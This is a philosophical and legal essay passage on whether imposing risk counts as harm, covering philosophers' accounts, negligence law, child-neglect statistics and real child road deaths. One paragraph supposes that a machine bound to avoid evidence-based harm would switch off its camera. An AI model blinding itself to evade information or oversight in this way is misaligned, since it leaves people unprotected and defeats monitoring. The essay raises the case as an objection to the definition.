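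5. So a pure risk can itself be a harm.

The first two steps respond to Rowe's claim that risks can't interfere with interests. Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. Hot weather can make it unsafe for a woman to go for a run, whatever she believes about the weather, and a heart condition can make her unsafe in the same way.

In the bingo case, Stefánsson says the harm starts when Beth presses the button, provided this makes it objectively possible for number 13 to come out. Stefánsson rejects Rowe's assumption that Adam is still at risk when a perfect predictor foresees that he will be fine. If perfect prediction is possible, the best-informed reasoner would share the prediction, and the probability is zero. The guardian then refuses to pay because there is no risk to remove. If perfect prediction isn't possible, Adam may well be at risk, and Rowe has given no reason why a guardian wouldn't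 pay.

This is a good answer to the predictor, but it limits which risks can be harmful. Suppose the world is deterministic and an ideal reasoner could work out in advance whether a car will hit the child. The probability that she is hit is then either 1 or 0. A pure risk never turns into injury, so its probability would always have been 0, and there would be no pure risks.

Stefánsson thinks pure risks can be harmful even if determinism is true. This requires some outcomes to be impossible to foresee. If they are impossible to foresee because of what people can currently find out, a new traffic sensor could stop a crossing from being harmful without changing anything on the road, which is close to Perry's complaint. If the laws of nature prevent anyone from foreseeing them, nobody can say how much of the 1 in 500 risk would remain.

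In a footnote, Stefánsson suggests using "Humean chances" instead, which depend on the overall pattern of events. A draw could then have a 1 in 20 chance even if its causes fixed the result. But it is less clear what to say about a predictor who knows the result, because the chance would apparently still be 1 in 20 and the guardian would still not pay.

Perry would object to step 3. The comparison with temperature makes it plausible that risk is a real feature of the world. But heat matters to a runner because it might make her ill, which suggests that safety matters only because injury does. Stefánsson takes the interest in safety for granted and doesn't give the moral argument Perry demands.

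### Two children at the bend

Suppose Nora and Leo each cross at the blind bend outside the rush hour. Their guardians are indoors. They know when and where the children are crossing, but not what traffic is nearby. When Nora crosses, the nearest car is two kilometres away. She needs six seconds to cross, and a car doing 30 miles an hour covers about 80 metres in that time, so no car can reach her. When Leo crosses, a car passes a metre behind him. He walks at a metre a second, so a stumble that delayed him by just over a second would have put him in its path. Suppose the chance of such a stumble was 1 in 50. Neither child notices anything.

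| What the probability depends on | Nora | Leo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guardians' evidence | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Frequency at that time and place | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Frequency, allowing for nearby cars | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| Best-informed reasoner, if nobody could foresee a stumble | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| Best-informed reasoner, if everything is foreseeable | 0 | 0 |

On Perry's and Rowe's views, neither child was harmed. On Stefánsson's account, Nora wasn't harmed, but Leo was if nobody could have foreseen whether he would stumble. Stefánsson's account fits ordinary talk about danger, since most people would say that Leo had a narrow escape and that Nora's crossing was safe. But this doesn't show that the danger was bad for Leo in itself, because people who call him lucky seem to mean that nothing bad happened to him.

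Stefánsson's account also covers fewer safe crossings than the broad definition seems to. In the town's records, no car was within 100 metres in 4,500 of the 5,000 crossings at the bend. If no car could have reached those children in time, they were never at risk in Stefánsson's sense, however careless it was to let them cross alone.

### A risk that a guardian can act on

Rowe adds that an objective account would be hard to use as a guide to action, because people usually can't tell what objective risk they are imposing. Nora's and Leo's guardians had the same evidence and could not have known which of them was letting a child walk in front of a car.

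This isn't a decisive objection, because people also don't know in advance which crossings will end in injury, and they still try to prevent injuries. A guardian can use his evidence to estimate the objective risk. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a car is near, and a nearby car would put the child at a 1 in 50 risk, his estimate is 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500.

Suppose an injury would be a harm of size *L*, and that being at an objective risk *p* is a further harm of size *cpL*, where *c* says how much risk-harm matters. The guardian doesn't know *p*, but on average he expects it to equal *q*, the probability of injury on his evidence. The total harm he expects is therefore

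*qL* + *cqL* = (1 + *c*)*qL*

Counting risk as a harm gives him more reason to put safety before, say, the child's enjoyment of the walk. But if the possible injury is the same on two routes, counting risk this way never changes which route he should think is safer.

The broad definition doesn't measure harm in this way, because it counts any risk as harm. Combined with Stefánsson's view of risk, this could lead to terrible advice. Suppose a guardian can send a child across at the bend or at a marked crossing, where there is always traffic but the risk of being hit is only 1 in 10,000. The child is certain to be at some risk at the marked crossing, but has only a 1 in 10 chance of being at any risk at the bend. A guardian who wanted to harm her as seldom as possible would choose the bend, even though she is twenty times as likely to be hit there.

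If risk is judged instead by the evidence a guardian or machine has, whether it has done harm can depend on what information it gathers. Suppose the threshold for harm is a risk of 1 in 200, and a guardian at an upstairs window can't reach the child in time. If he doesn't look out, the risk on his evidence is 1 in 500, so he has not harmed her. If he looks, there is a 1 in 10 chance that he will see a car. The risk on his evidence would then be 1 in 50, and he would have harmed her. A machine that had to avoid harm in this sense would therefore have a reason to switch off its camera.

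One could prevent this by basing the probability on the evidence the system ought to have, as Perry's 2007 chapter recommends for moral questions about risk. Handfield and Pisciotta similarly use the probability that someone could reasonably be expected to work out. A guardian can act on that figure, and it is the same for Nora as for Leo. But they use it to decide when imposing a risk is wrong. It is no reason to think that crossing made Nora any worse off, since there was no car within two kilometres.

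## Risk as a wrong rather than a harm

The main rival to the broad definition holds that imposing certain risks on people wrongs them, whether or not it harms them. It builds on cases like Nora's. She was never in danger at the blind bend, but her guardian didn't know that, and he may have wronged her by letting her cross there alone.

### Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate

In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) defends a version of this view with a story about two housemates, Shooter and Target. While Target is asleep, Shooter comes into her room, points a revolver at her in a game of Russian roulette, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never plays again.

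Bowen assumes that what Shooter did matters morally. He asks whether a risk of harm is itself harmful, and whether that is why it matters. He answers no to both, but the second answer doesn't depend entirely on the first. If risk harms people in only a few of the cases where it matters, something else must make it matter in the rest.

He is more sympathetic to the desire argument than most critics are. He grants that a person can know everything about her situation beforehand except how it will turn out, and that with this knowledge she could still want to avoid a risk. But he raises the familiar objection that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid injuries. In one of his examples, Dan hopes for snow because he wants to ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Target's wish not to be at risk seems similar, so frustrating it does her no harm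 unless she gets hurt.

Bowen allows that somebody might want to avoid risk for its own sake. But then Shooter would harm only housemates with this unusual desire, and her game is just as bad when she plays it on anyone else. The autonomy argument also leaves out some victims, since it's hard to say which option a sleeping person loses. In response to Placani's appeal to dignity, Bowen argues that putting people at risk is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty.

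These objections don't apply to someone who thinks that everybody has an interest in safety, regardless of what they want. Bowen briefly argues against this view too, on the grounds that a person's wellbeing is what is safe or unsafe, so if safety were part of wellbeing, it would be defined partly in terms of itself. It seems one could avoid this by defining safety as protection from injury. His argument about double counting, discussed below, is more serious.

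### Strong rights and defensive force

Bowen admits that moral theory would be easier if risk were a harm. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If risk is not a harm, a literal reading of this principle would leave Shooter free to play.

Another difficulty is explaining the strength of rights. Many theories tie a right's strength to how badly off people would be if others ignored it, which is why the right not to be tortured is stronger than the right not to be slapped. Target's right against Shooter seems very strong, even though the game left her no worse off.

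Defensive force raises a similar problem. Imagine that a third housemate sees Shooter raise the gun, tackles her and breaks her wrist. On most theories, the harm defenders do must be proportionate to the harm they prevent. If the chamber was empty and risk is not a harm, the tackle prevented no harm. Shooter would then have had a right not to be tackled, and perhaps a right to fight back, which is hard to believe.

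One solution is to judge what people may do, and what rights they have, by the evidence. The third housemate had to act before anyone could know where the bullet was, and a one-in-six chance of death easily justifies a broken wrist. Bowen mentions this option but sketches another, which he calls the Safety Condition. It says that X has a right that Y do something only if two things are true:

- Y's not doing it would leave X worse off in at least one close possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone.
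- The loss to X in that world is serious enough to put Y under a duty.

Bowen borrows an illustration from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second easily could have. Target was like the second ball, because the bullet could easily have been in the next chamber.

Leo was too, since a stumble of just over a second would have put him in front of the car. The condition allows that his guardian violated his rights, but it implies that Nora's equally careless guardian did not violate hers, because no car could easily have hit her. Judging by the evidence seems better here, because the two guardians had the same information and acted the same way. The condition also leaves it unclear how strong Target's right is. If its strength depends only on what she loses in the close world, her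 right against a game with one bullet is no weaker than her right against a game with five.

### If every risk violates a right, so does driving

Shooter's game suggests that people have a right not to face any risk of harm from others. In her essay "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She thinks she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. If the neighbour had a right against every risk, turning on the stove would violate it even when nothing went wrong. A careful driver passing a school would likewise violate the rights of every child on the pavement, because driving past puts each of them at some small risk. Bowen notes that Thomson saw the appeal of a right against risk but did not think we have one.

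Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, examines several responses to the problem that everyday activities put others at risk. David McCarthy accepts that these activities infringe people's rights, but says that this is permissible when the reasons are good enough. For example, someone who urgently needs a drug to survive may take it from another person's stockpile without asking. Smith replies that many everyday risks are imposed for trivial reasons. A man who makes toast puts his neighbour at a tiny risk of dying in a fire, and someone who drives to buy ice cream also puts others at risk. A right that can be overridden for such reasons gives people little protection.

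McCarthy also says, following Thomson, that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose a risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on his neighbour because someone has offered him toast if he does. He only wants the toast, but his behaviour is hardly better than Shooter's.

A threshold would excuse the toast and most driving, but Smith shows that it would also excuse some kinds of Russian roulette. Suppose people have a right only against risks above 1 in 500,000. A player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires once at someone. The risk to his victim is 1 in 600,000, so he violates nobody's rights.

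Thresholds also favour spreading risk across many people. In an example from McCarthy, a man can dump a chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. But dumping it in the river is far more likely to harm somebody, with a chance of about 63% if the risks are independent.

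### Measuring risk by what would be abnormal

Smith's solution is to measure risk in a second way, by how abnormal it would be for an action to lead to harm. The harm is abnormal in this sense if it would need some special explanation beyond the action itself, whether or not it is rare. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, people will want to know about the wiring and why nobody raised the alarm. But if a player shoots his victim, no special explanation is needed, however many revolvers he had to choose from, because one of them was loaded.

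To make this more precise, Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. Let *r*(*A*) be the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone does *A*, and *r*(*A* and harm) the rank of the most normal worlds in which *A* leads to harm. Then

abnormality of harm = *r*(*A* and harm) − *r*(*A*)

For roulette the answer is 0, the highest possible risk on this measure, and for toast it might be 7. People have a right that others not make this number too low.

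The measure also removes the advantage of spreading risk. If it would be normal for the chemical to harm somebody downstream, there is a normal world in which it harms a particular person. So a high risk to a group is always a high risk to at least one of its members.

This gives sensible results in the central road cases. A careful driver would hit a child on the pavement only if something abnormal happened, such as a tyre bursting or the driver fainting, so ordinary driving doesn't violate the child's right. A child who crosses alone at a blind bend in steady traffic is more like Target, because it would be no more abnormal for a car to be at the bend than fifty metres before it. A father who holds his daughter's hand and waits for the green light exposes her only to abnormal events, such as a driver running the red light. Applying the account to guardians assumes that children also have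 a right to be protected by their guardians, since Smith's right is only against actions that impose risk.

The table compares three versions of the right. In the last row, one car a week comes along the lane at a random time and hits the child if it arrives during the six seconds she takes to cross. A week has 604,800 seconds, so her risk is 6 in 604,800, or about 1 in 100,000.

| Case | Right against any risk | Right against risks above 1 in 1,000 | Right against normal outcomes |
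| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A careful driver passes a child on the pavement | Violated | Not violated | Not violated |
| A guardian lets a child cross alone at a busy blind bend, at a risk of 1 in 500 | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| A guardian uses a marked crossing where so many drivers run the red light that the risk is 1 in 400 | Violated | Violated | Probably not violated |
| A guardian lets a child cross alone at a blind bend on a lane with one car a week | Violated | Not violated | Violated |

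The marked crossing is awkward for Smith's view. Each time a driver runs the light, the event requires an explanation, but a guardian who knows how often it happens should cross somewhere else. Smith points out that people could have both a right against probable harm and a right against normal harm, and the first would cover the crossing.

Having both rights doesn't resolve the country lane case. The child's risk is the same as in roulette with one bullet among 16,800 revolvers, and it seems just as normal in Smith's sense. Yet hardly anyone would put a parent who allows the crossing in the same category as Shooter. Calling a car on such a quiet lane abnormal comes close to measuring normality by frequency, which Smith rules out.

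Smith acknowledges that the result can depend on how much the description of an action includes. Injury is a normal outcome of "crossing at the bend", but not of "crossing at the bend with no car for two kilometres". This resembles the problem of choosing a class of crossings, but it is less serious here. The question is what the guardian owed the child, so a defender of the right can use the description that the guardian ought to have had in mind.

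### Why a careless driver who misses owes nothing

Negligence law already forbids people to impose unreasonable risks on each other, but the person at risk can't sue until an injury occurs. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, argue for dropping this requirement. (This is Ronen Perry, not the Stephen Perry who argues that risk is not a harm.) Someone who sues for negligence in the United States usually has to prove four things:

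- The defendant owed them a duty of care.
- The defendant breached it.
- They suffered harm.
- The breach caused the harm.

A driver who speeds past a child without hitting her has breached his duty but owes her no damages. Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter, lost his case under the same rule. His railway employer had negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years, and he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims because he had no symptoms.

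Some courts have stretched the meaning of "harm" in a narrow group of cases. If a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 25%, and full damages would be $1 million, the court may award 15% of that, or $150,000. But judges developed this rule mainly for patients who have already suffered an injury and can't prove that the negligence caused it. According to Adar and Perry, courts have not accepted the general claim that increased risk is a harm.

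Adar and Perry also reject that claim. They find it "highly dubious" that risk alone makes anyone worse off, and they object that a single fact would then prove both the breach and the harm. They prefer to treat the breach itself as a wrong. The duty is to keep risks to others reasonable, so someone who fails to do so has broken it before anybody gets hurt. They compare this to trespass and breach of contract, where the victim can sue without suffering any loss.

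Adar and Perry also make an economic argument, using a test from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss. Suppose a haulage firm's lorries speed past a school. Speed limiters would cost £20,000 a year and would prevent a one-in-ten yearly chance of an accident costing £1 million. *PL* is £100,000, so the firm is negligent. Under the present rule, the parents have to wait for an accident before they can sue for negligence. Under their proposal, a court could order the firm to fit the limiters now.

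The main objection concerns freedom. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who also write about tort law, think people need a "buffer zone for free action", in which their mistakes don't expose them to lawsuits unless someone gets hurt. Adar and Perry answer that the standard of care already balances freedom and safety, so nobody needs extra freedom to be negligent. This answers only part of the objection. Under the standard, a father shouldn't look at his phone near a road, but it doesn't follow that his daughter should be able to sue him each time he does.

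Compensating people for risk could also make defendants pay twice. Suppose a company negligently exposes 500 children to a 1 in 500 risk of an injury costing £500,000. If each child receives the value of the risk, £1,000, the company pays £500,000. On average one child is then injured and the company pays another £500,000, so it pays £1 million for an expected loss of £500,000. Deducting the £1,000 already paid to the injured child barely reduces the total. Adar and Perry suggest letting each person sue only once, for the risk or for the injury. That prevents double payment, but it's harsh on a child who accepts £1,000 for the risk and then can't sue when the injury occurs.

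There could also be 500 claims for every injury. Adar and Perry expect far fewer, partly because pedestrians rarely know when a passing driver is being negligent. Court orders avoid most of these problems because one order can protect everybody, but they are no use against a driver who has already gone past.

### Counting the injured child twice

Paying twice is the legal counterpart of the broad definition's double-counting problem, which arises when a child is at risk and then breaks her leg. Bowen illustrates the problem with an example in which someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of electrocution and another to a 25% chance. Electrocution is a harm of 100, and the risk of it is a harm in proportion to its probability.

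| | First victim | Second victim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm of being at risk | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm if electrocuted, counting both | 150 | 125 |
| Total harm if electrocuted, counting the injury only | 100 | 100 |
| Extra harm from the electrocution in that case | 50 | 75 |

If both are electrocuted, it seems wrong to say the first has suffered more than the second, especially if the cause is lightning. Finkelstein and Placani therefore say that the injury absorbs the risk-harm, which gives the totals in the third row. Bowen objects that the electrocution then makes the first victim only 50 worse off than if she had escaped it, and the second 75 worse off, although their shocks were identical.

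That result may be less absurd than it looks. If someone scratches a car and then wrecks it, the wreck costs the owner a little less than it would have without the scratch. But the scratch lowers the value of something that the wreck destroys, whereas Finkelstein's passengers are supposed to be worse off *during* the flight, as they would be if they were in pain. A later crash doesn't cancel an earlier hour of pain, and it's hard to see why it should cancel an hour of being at risk. Bowen asks for an explanation and doubts that there is a good one.

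Someone who calls the exposure a wrong avoids this problem. They can say that the first victim was wronged more than the second, because the attacker put her life at greater risk, even though the two suffered equal harm.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Engineers have practical reasons for distinguishing risk from harm. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Harm traditionally means damage, above all to people's physical health. Risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. A hazard is something that could lead to harm, such as a driverless car misreading a "slow down" sign in fog.

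At the blind bend, the hazard is a car coming round while a child is in the road, and the harm might be a broken leg. Distinguishing the hazard from the harm helps a council decide what to do. A footbridge would remove the hazard, a crossing guard would make a collision less likely, and a lower speed limit would make a collision less likely and injuries less severe. If the council called all of these "reducing harm", it would find it harder to tell which problem it had solved.

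The broad definition would also make statistics on harm less useful. Imagine one town where 1,000 children a year cross dangerous roads alone and cars injure ten of them, and another where 2,000 children cross and cars injure one. By the broad definition, the second town would have twice as many harmed children as the first, despite having a tenth of the injuries. Anyone comparing how dangerous the roads were would have to separate the injuries from the exposures again.

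Engineers also recognize that some risk nearly always remains, so they ask whether it is acceptable, and to whom. Under the broad definition, a footbridge that everyone considers acceptably safe still harms each person who crosses it.

### How "harm" and "safety" widen

Another worry is that wide definitions keep getting wider. The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" for the way that words connected with harm come to cover milder cases or new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to include single and unintentional acts, as well as the behaviour of adults at work.

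Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has done the same in AI. They start from the engineering definition, which focuses on health, property and the environment. They find that the word has expanded in AI outwards to systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction, and downwards to users' moods and emotional wellbeing. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

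Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. It may help people notice damage they used to overlook, and it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean. But it has caused disputes about what the field is for, and a word that covers everything doesn't help set priorities. Their evidence consists of statements by governments, researchers and journalists, so it doesn't measure how fast the word has spread. Some of the contrast may also be between engineers and AI researchers rather than between past and present.

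The broad definition seems especially likely to expand in this way. It already counts any chance of injury as harm, however small. If "healthy" then comes to include emotional wellbeing, a mother harms her son by letting him audition for a play, because he may be upset if he doesn't get a part.

### Does one word make prevention a duty?

The best defense of the broad definition is that counting risk as harm makes prevention a duty. Almost everyone accepts a duty not to harm the people in their care. If leaving a child at risk is already harm, a guardian has to act before the car arrives, and he can't excuse himself afterwards because it missed. Counting risk as harm would also give Target a strong right, justify the tackle and satisfy Mill's harm principle.

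A separate duty about risk would achieve most of what the broad definition of harm is meant to achieve. The duty of care in negligence is already a duty about risk, and the court orders Adar and Perry propose would enforce it before anyone got hurt. Criminal law contains similar rules, such as New York's offence of reckless endangerment. These rules can also specify which risks are unreasonable. A guardian who counts every risk as a harm still has to find the least harmful option, so he needs to know how likely each injury is and how bad it would be. The broad definition drops these distinctions, which engineers keep.

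The reply is more convincing where a rule mentions only harm and nobody is likely to rewrite it. If a social worker or a judge may step in only after finding "harm", the definition of that word can determine whether anyone protects a neglected child before she gets hurt.

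## Children, roads and the law of neglect

Social workers, prosecutors and judges regularly have to decide whether a parent has neglected a child who was in danger. Some must decide before anyone has been hurt, so they need some idea of how dangerous it is for a child to cross a busy road alone.

### Crossing a virtual road

Psychologists at the University of Iowa measured this without endangering anybody. In *Changes in perception–action tuning over long time scales*, O'Neal, Jiang and colleagues (2018) asked children aged 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and a group of adults, to walk across a road projected on large screens around them. Each person crossed a single lane 20 times, for about 2,000 crossings in all, according to the University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed* (2017). The virtual cars travelled at 25 miles an hour, two to five seconds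 apart.

Cars hit the six-year-olds in 8% of their crossings, the eight-year-olds in 6%, the ten-year-olds in 5% and the twelve-year-olds in 2%, and never hit anyone aged 14 or over.

O'Neal and colleagues found that younger children chose more of the small gaps in traffic and fewer of the large ones. The youngest walked as fast as the adults, but they were slower to step out after a car had passed, which left them less time to cross. Twelve-year-olds still timed this step worse than adults, but they made up for it by waiting for bigger gaps. *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations* also found that children under 11 took more risks with short gaps, and that they looked more often at things unrelated to crossing.

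A risk of 8% is forty times the 1 in 500 assumed earlier for the blind bend. At that rate, a child who crossed twice a day would have a 43% chance of getting through a school week without being hit. Real crossings can't be nearly that dangerous, since cars injured about 8,000 pedestrians aged 14 and under in the United States in 2014, and killed 207. The virtual traffic never stopped, and the children couldn't look for a quieter place to cross. But the national figures may understate the risk to a child on her own, because adults keep most six-year-olds away from busy roads or hold their hands. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the differences between ages than about the risk of any real crossing.

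A twelve-year-old crossing a road alone faces perhaps a quarter of the risk that a six-year-old would face on the same road. Under the broad definition, a guardian who lets either child cross alone harms that child.

### Two counts of maltreated children

For decades, the US government has counted maltreated children in two ways, one of which includes children who were only in danger. Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues (2010) report the latest count in *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)*. They collected cases from child protection agencies in 122 counties and recruited 10,791 professionals, such as teachers, police officers and hospital staff, to report any maltreated children they came across. From three months of reports, they estimated national totals for a year in 2005–2006.

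The stricter count uses the Harm Standard, which generally requires that abuse or neglect has demonstrably hurt the child. If the neglect is poor supervision, the injury must be serious or fatal. A child who runs into the road while nobody is watching therefore counts if a car breaks her leg, but not if it only bruises her.

The Endangerment Standard includes all these children and adds others who have not yet been hurt. These others count if the professional who reported them thought the maltreatment had put them in danger, or if a child protection agency investigated and upheld the case.

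Sedlak and colleagues estimated that 1,256,600 children, or one in 58, had suffered maltreatment under the Harm Standard. Under the Endangerment Standard, the estimate was 2,905,800, or one in 25. The table sorts the children by the worst thing that happened to them. The columns don't add up exactly because the figures are rounded.

| Worst outcome | Harm Standard | Endangerment Standard | Difference |
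| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Serious harm | 487,900 | 509,300 | 21,400 |
| Moderate harm | 694,700 | 1,021,300 | 326,600 |
| Harm inferred from the kind of maltreatment | 71,500 | 227,300 | 155,800 |
| In danger but not yet harmed | – | 1,145,500 | 1,145,500 |
| Total | 1,256,600 | 2,905,800 | 1,649,200 |

About 70% of the gap consists of children who were in danger but unharmed. The remaining half a million or so had suffered some harm, but the stricter Harm Standard left them out because the injury was too slight to count for that kind of neglect or because the standard does not cover the carer responsible.

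The wider standard, which includes endangered children, raises the number of abused children by 51% and the number of neglected children by 192%. The larger increase for neglect makes sense because hitting a child usually hurts her at once, while leaving her alone may not hurt her for months.

The choice of standard also affects whether things seem to be improving. Between 1993 and 2005–2006, the Harm Standard total fell by 19%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, while the Endangerment Standard total hardly changed. The biggest change came earlier, when the number of children in danger but unharmed rose from 254,000 in 1986 to 1,032,000 in 1993. Both studies used the same definitions, but the count depends on what professionals regard as dangerous, so some of the increase may have come from changes in their judgement.

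Neither standard goes as far as the broad definition. The Endangerment Standard applies only if a carer has mistreated the child. It also lists endangered children separately from harmed ones, so readers who don't think risk is a harm can ignore the row for endangered children.

### "Likely to suffer significant harm"

English law also lets the authorities act before a child is injured, without calling the danger itself a harm. Under section 31 of the Children Act 1989, a court can place a child in a local council's care only if she is suffering significant harm or is likely to suffer it. The harm, or the likelihood of it, must usually result from care that falls below what one could reasonably expect of a parent. "Harm" means ill-treatment or damage to the child's health or development. To decide whether such damage is significant, the court compares the child's health or development with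 what one could reasonably expect of a similar child. The broad definition of harm lacks both this standard of care and this baseline.

In ordinary English, "likely" often means "more likely than not". The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that reading in *Re H* in December 1995. Lord Nicholls said that harm is likely if there is "a real possibility" of it, one that nobody could sensibly ignore given how serious the harm would be. The more serious the harm, therefore, the lower the probability required. A court may act on a one-in-twenty chance that a child will die, but would not act on the same chance of a grazed knee.

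The court is stricter about the facts behind the prediction. In *Re H*, a girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her, and the council wanted to protect her younger sisters. The judge suspected that she was telling the truth but did not find it more likely than not. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that this suspicion could not count, because only facts proved on the balance of probabilities can support a finding about the future.

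This can produce odd results. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a man abused one child, and a 50% chance that he will abuse her sister if he did. Ignoring any risk from an innocent man, the sister's risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, but the court must treat the abuse as not having happened. Now suppose the chance that he abused the first child is 60%, and the chance that he will abuse her sister if he did is 30%. The sister's risk is 18%, but the court treats the abuse as proved and sees a 30% risk. It may therefore protect the sister in the second case but not in the first, where her risk is slightly higher.

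The rule exists to stop councils from taking children away on suspicion alone. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court applied it to a mother whose first baby had died of injuries that either she or the baby's father had inflicted. No court had been able to establish which. The Supreme Court held that this uncertainty could not by itself show that the children she was now looking after were likely to suffer harm.

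If a child has crossed a busy road unhurt, the English test treats the crossing as evidence of how her guardian will look after her in future. It might carry some weight if he sends her across every day, but it may show very little if the family has since moved to a village with no traffic. Under the broad definition, the crossing was a harm when it happened, wherever the family lives now.

### Raquel Nelson

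In April 2010, Raquel Nelson got off a bus in Marietta, Georgia, with her three children and began crossing a four-lane highway away from a crosswalk to get home. A van hit them and killed her four-year-old son, A.J. The driver fled. Inside Edition's *Jaywalking Mother Avoids Prison Time After Son Was Killed* reports that he already had two hit-and-run convictions, pleaded guilty and received six months in prison.

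Prosecutors charged Nelson too. In July 2011 a jury convicted her of vehicular homicide for crossing outside the crosswalk, though she was on foot. She could have gone to prison for three years, according to the Associated Press (2011). The judge gave her a year's probation and, unusually, offered her a new trial, which she accepted. Streetsblog SF's *Georgia Prosecutor Continues Case Against Raquel Nelson* (2012) notes that the jury was all white and Nelson is African-American, and that she was injured trying to prevent the collision.

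The case ended in June 2013, when prosecutors dropped the homicide charge and Nelson pleaded guilty to jaywalking and paid a $200 fine, according to Streetsblog USA's *Raquel Nelson Finally Cleared of Homicide Charges, Pleads to Jaywalking* (2013). By then the case had become a national example of how badly designed roads endanger people who have to walk.

### Two brothers in Gastonia

On the evening of 27 May 2025, seven-year-old Legend Jenkins and his ten-year-old brother were walking home from a Subway restaurant in Gastonia, North Carolina. They tried to cross West Hudson Boulevard in the middle of a block, and a Jeep hit Legend, who died in hospital. Two days later, police charged both parents with involuntary manslaughter and child neglect, according to the city's announcement, *Parents Charged Following Fatal Crash That Killed 7-Year-Old in Gastonia* (McGinty, 2025). Good Morning America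 reported that the parents were in jail on bonds of $1.5 million.

Samuele Jenkins, the father, had sent the boys out for food. His lawyer said the mother, Jessica Ivey, was against the trip but Jenkins talked her into it, thinking he could keep control by phone, according to WSOC-TV's *Parents plead guilty after boy fatally struck by car in Gastonia*. Ivey was at the supermarket next to the restaurant when the boys came out. She told reporters she had spoken to them and that they had insisted on walking home. The prosecutor said security video showed no such conversation. The family lived two blocks away, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Prosecutors Offer Plea Deals to Parents of 7-Year-Old Boy Killed by Car* (2025).

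In June 2025 both parents pleaded guilty to felony child abuse inflicting serious injury. Each received a suspended prison sentence of 19 to 32 months and three years' probation. The district attorney said their decisions had caused the harm to their son, but that they deserved mercy rather than prison. Investigators found no sign that the driver had been speeding or done anything else wrong, and she faced no charges.

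### What the parents could have prevented

Once the van was coming at her family, Nelson could do little, though she evidently tried. Her last good chance to keep A.J. safe was at the kerb, where she could have headed for a crosswalk with three children. If "cannot prevent" is read in terms of safe states, she harmed him by stepping into the road, and that would be true even if the van had missed.

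But the broad definition applies only to whoever is in charge of the child, and other people could have prevented this death more easily. The driver could have stayed off the road, and the authorities could have put a crosswalk by the bus stop. Jodie Plumert, one of the psychologists behind the virtual-road experiments, recommends putting crosswalks where children are likely to cross and the traffic doesn't stop. If harm includes failing to keep people safe, whoever designs a road is at least as much a part of "the system" as a mother getting off a bus.

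In Gastonia, an adult beside the boys could have done much more. Jenkins gave up most of his control when they left the house, because he could warn them by phone but couldn't pull them back from the kerb. He could still have told them to wait for their mother. Ivey had the last real opportunity to protect them, since she was next door and could have walked home with them. Whether she spoke to them first makes little difference here. The ten-year-old reached for his brother at the last second but was too late to save him.

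The danger was also foreseeable. Most parents know that seven-year-olds are bad at judging traffic, even if they don't know the Iowa figures. A careful guardian would probably not have let a boy of that age cross a busy boulevard with only his brother. Nelson was already crossing with her child, which is what would have helped in Gastonia.

Neither prosecution treated risk as a harm in itself. The most serious charges depended on a death, so a family that made the same crossing an hour earlier and got home safely could not have been charged with homicide. The broad definition makes no such distinction, which has some appeal because the luckier parents behaved no better. But it would also count every family's crossing from Nelson's bus stop as a case of harm, just as it counts hers.

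### Blame and estimates of danger

Any rule that counts risk as harm needs somebody to estimate the risk. In *No Child Left Alone* (2016), Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka tested whether people's opinion of a parent affects their estimate. Participants read about children whose parents had left them alone for a while, and judged how much danger the children were in. The circumstances stayed the same, but the parent's reason for leaving varied, such as going to work or meeting a lover.

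In six studies, the less acceptable people found the reason a child was left alone, the more danger they thought the child was in. Thomas and colleagues had wondered whether people were using the risk scale to show disapproval because they had no other way to express it. They therefore asked some participants for a separate moral judgement, expecting their risk estimates to fall. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that disapproval instead inflated the estimates even more.

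Some of the effect might arise because a parent's reason for leaving is evidence of how careful the parent is. A mother who leaves a child to meet a lover might also be the sort of person who forgets to lock the door. But this doesn't easily explain why people judged the danger to be lower when parents left involuntarily, for instance because of an accident. Such a parent has had no time to lock anything or ask a neighbour to listen out, so the child should be in more danger.

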